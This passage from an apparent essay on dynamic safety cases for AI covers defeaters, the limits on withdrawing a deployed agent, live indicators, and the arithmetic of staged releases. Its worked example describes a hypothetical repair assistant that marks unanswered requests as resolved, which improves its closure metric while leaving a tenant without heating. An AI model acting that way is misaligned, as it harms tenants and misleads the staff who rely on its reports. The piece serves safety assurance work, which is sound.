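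The card links this finding to the claim it weakens. It also records that keeping the camera from pointing too close to the sun fixes the problem, but that this fix is not available on every aircraft. The defeater therefore stays open, and operators need a fallback such as a quick descent. A developer who only recorded "sensor fault fixed" would lose this information. Gohar and colleagues also noticed that some published defeaters amount to "Unless it doesn't work", which gives an engineer nothing to investigate. They have not yet studied how other people use the cards.

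In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) apply *Assurance 2.0* to an imaginary robotics company that wants a frontier AI agent to write code for robots that work beside people. The company would rely partly on the claim that it can take the agent out of service, and Barrett and colleagues raise three challenges to this claim. Time passes between detecting a problem and responding to it, the model's capabilities may grow during the period the claim covers, and some of the agent's code may already be in products that customers have bought, where it would remain after the agent was switched off.

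They also suggest that decision-makers record any unease they feel, to help find new defeaters. OpenAI's testers had this kind of unease about GPT-4o, and a form with a place for it might have made them harder to overrule. Barrett and colleagues report that their analysis changed the decision and the system as well as the argument. But they developed the method themselves, and nobody has used it for a real release.

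### Claims tied to live indicators

A dynamic safety case links claims to measurements from the system in use, so that a bad reading casts doubt on a particular claim. Lee and colleagues describe a version for frontier AI by Cârlan and colleagues, who call the measurements safety performance indicators.

In *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2017), Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues automated much of this for software that adjusts itself. One example is an underwater vehicle that must take at least 20 accurate measurements and use no more than 120 joules on its sensors for every 10 metres it travels. If a sensor slows down or fails, the software looks for a new speed and combination of sensors, checks mathematically that they meet the requirements, and adds the result to the safety case. If it finds no suitable settings within two seconds, the vehicle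 stops.

Calinescu and colleagues assume that the requirements are already correct, and they keep the evidence up to date without updating the hazards. For example, if a stopped vehicle could drift into the path of a ship, the software could keep rechecking its four requirements without revealing the danger.

Someone has to update both the hazard log and the indicators with what happens in use. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) includes this among the minimum requirements for an AI safety case in operation. The developer should also define the events that trigger a reassessment, such as a model update or a jump in capability, and the conditions under which the safety case no longer holds.

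### A worked revision

Suppose that a housing association uses an AI assistant to answer tenants' messages and arrange repairs. Its hazard log has three entries: wrong advice about gas leaks, disclosure of personal data, and repairs sent to the wrong address. The safety case makes four claims:

- C1: The assistant is acceptably safe for handling repairs.
- C2: Staff have reduced the risk from every hazard in the log to a tolerable level.
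- C3: The log contains every hazard that could seriously harm a tenant.
- C4: If C3 is wrong, staff will notice the harm and contain it in time.

The association has also stated what happens if C3 fails. When anyone reports a serious harm that is missing from the log, the duty manager must that same day stop the assistant from changing or closing repair requests, without waiting for the cause to be found.

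In January, a caseworker visits an elderly tenant who has had no heating for nine days. The assistant had marked the repair as resolved because the tenant did not reply to a follow-up message. Every indicator is within its limits, and the average time to close a request has improved, partly because the assistant closes requests when tenants don't reply.

The revision goes as follows:

1. The manager records the report as a defeater of C3, which is now false. C4 also loses support, because a chance visit revealed the problem and monitoring did not. C2 still stands, but it can't support C1 alone, so the association stops relying on C1.
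2. The manager takes away the assistant's power to change or close requests. It can still receive messages and pass them to staff.
3. Staff phone every tenant whose request the assistant closed without a reply. Restricting the assistant doesn't reopen those requests, just as switching off the robotics company's agent doesn't remove its code from robots.
4. Engineers find the cause, change the rule so that silence never counts as a successful repair, and test the change.
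5. A second team, which has not seen the hazard log, searches for other hazards. The manager restores the assistant's powers only if C3 and C4 have new support.

If the association stopped after step 4, it would repeat the mistake in the insulin pump example, and C3 would rest on the same search that had just failed. If it can't support C3 a second time, it could let staff close all requests permanently and make a narrower claim about an assistant that only takes messages.

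### When the indicators look fine

The housing example shows an obvious weakness of dynamic safety cases, which is that an indicator tracks only what somebody thought to measure. Gohar and colleagues make a similar objection to existing monitoring frameworks, which need triggers specified in advance and don't deal with changes in context. The association could also collect information that needs no predefined category, such as caseworkers' reports and tenants' complaints in their own words. These are slower and harder to interpret than a number. The person who reports a cold flat may not know that an AI system closed the request, so someone has to read the reports with that possibility in mind.

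A documented search can also be a poor one. As Rushby puts it, engineers have to explore "potentially infinite spaces with only finite resources", so even a long, well-documented search may miss important hazards. Having independent teams search helps, since different people miss different hazards. Language models may also be able to help. *CoDefeater* (2024) explores in two case studies whether they can find defeaters that analysts could use. But if the teams consult the same model, their searches are no longer independent.

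Developers could also test the search by planting faults in a copy of their system and counting how many the searchers find. In the deployment that Mylius analysed, the company does something similar when it regularly checks its monitors with staged attacks. A low score would be a clear warning, but a high score would be less informative because the person who planted the faults had to think of them first.

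The most serious objection is that revision comes after people have been exposed to the harm. Developers can reply that a staged release exposes fewer people at first. How much this helps depends on how they discover the problem. Suppose the assistant wrongly closes 40 requests a day when every tenant has access, and 2 a day when 5% do. If an audit finds the fault after 30 days and the manager acts a day later, a full release affects 31 × 40 = 1,240 tenants and a staged release affects 31 × 2 = 62.

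Now suppose there is no audit and only one affected tenant in 100 complains. On average, 100 tenants are affected by the time of the first complaint, however slowly the association releases the assistant. Another day's delay brings the total to about 140 with a full release and 102 with a staged one, so the staged release helps much less here. A short trial could also end before anyone complains. A 30-day trial affects 60 tenants, and the chance that none of them complains is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%. If none did, the association would probably give the assistant to everyone.

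Staged release therefore works much better when staff actively look for harm. If they phoned every tenant whose request the assistant closed during the trial, they would probably find the fault within days. Calling everyone is practical only with a small group, which is a good reason to start small. Like any monitoring, staged release is weak against sudden disasters and very slow harms.

Keeping the argument current also takes a lot of work. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that live data can overwhelm the people who maintain a safety case, and that automatic updating of arguments still lacks common standards and reliable tools. Even with perfect tools, someone has to act on the result, and Mylius's example of the delayed shutdown shows how commercial pressure could interfere. Naming the person and the action beforehand should help, as should choosing a first action that causes so little disruption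 that people will take it before they are certain. A pattern can include blanks for both the person and the action, but the right action depends on the system. The housing association needs only minutes to stop the assistant from closing requests, whereas the robotics company might have to recall its robots.
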